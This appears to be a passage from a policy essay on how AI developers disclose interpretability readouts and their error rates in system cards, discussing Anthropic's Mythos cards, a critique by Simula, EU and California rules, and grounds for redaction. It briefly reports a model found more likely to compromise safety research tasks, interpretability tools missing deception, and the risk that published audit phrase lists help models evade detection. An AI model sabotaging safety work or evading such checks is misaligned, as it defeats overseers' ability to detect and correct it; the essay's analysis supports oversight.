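Current system cards contain some of these entries. For the Mythos 5.1 readouts, Anthropic disclosed that it used an early snapshot and how it chose the transcripts. But it would have to list the error rate for claims about what the model knew as "not measured". The best published rates for other kinds of claim come from a paper about a different model, Opus 4.6.

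Outsiders also struggle to check what the cards do report. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared system cards and found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because these depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't access. Similar practices are common across the industry. Readouts are even harder to check without the model's activations.

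Simula also criticised where Anthropic put bad news. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card included this result, but Simula thought it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. An error rate in an appendix could be just as easy to miss, so it belongs beside the finding it qualifies.

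The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining how they assessed severe risks and why they consider those risks acceptable. The report must include random samples of inputs and outputs from relevant evaluations, which makes it harder to show only favourable examples. The public may see only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

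California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might come close to making such a statement if it announced that its interpretability tools had found no deception while knowing that they miss most deception.

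Neither the code nor the act specifically requires developers to disclose an interpretability tool's error rate. A developer could probably comply with both while describing a readout in one confident sentence. Regulators could fix this by requiring developers to complete the six entries for any readout they cite. This would not require new measurements, since developers could write "not measured" where needed, even for several entries.

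### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Transcripts can contain users' personal information or customers' code. A list of the phrases and tokens that auditors look for could help someone build a model that avoids them, and future models might learn it from public text. Details of layers and training data could help competitors. California's act lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic already publishes a redacted version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

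User privacy and the risk of evasion justify withholding transcripts, prompts and some technical details, but they rarely justify withholding counts. Reporting that a tool flagged 12 of 80 unknowing cases reveals nothing about a user and very little about how to evade the tool. If the evidence behind a count is sensitive, the developer can let an outside evaluator examine it in confidence and publish the evaluator's conclusion.

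Developers may also fear disclosure because a company that publishes a 15% false-alarm rate can look worse than a rival that has never measured its own. Simula could criticise the results for Mythos 5 partly because Anthropic had published them. It also judged that Anthropic gave more information than its competitors on comparisons with other models and on test material that had leaked into training data. The developers' concern is a fair complaint about how people read system cards, and a good argument for requiring the same entries from every developer, since a company would then gain nothing by leaving its error rates unmeasured.

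The people inside the company who approve the release should receive every entry in full, including the failed checks and the findings left out, even if the public version is redacted. None of these reasons for redaction applies to them. They can already see confidential material, and they are the most likely to act on a mistaken finding.
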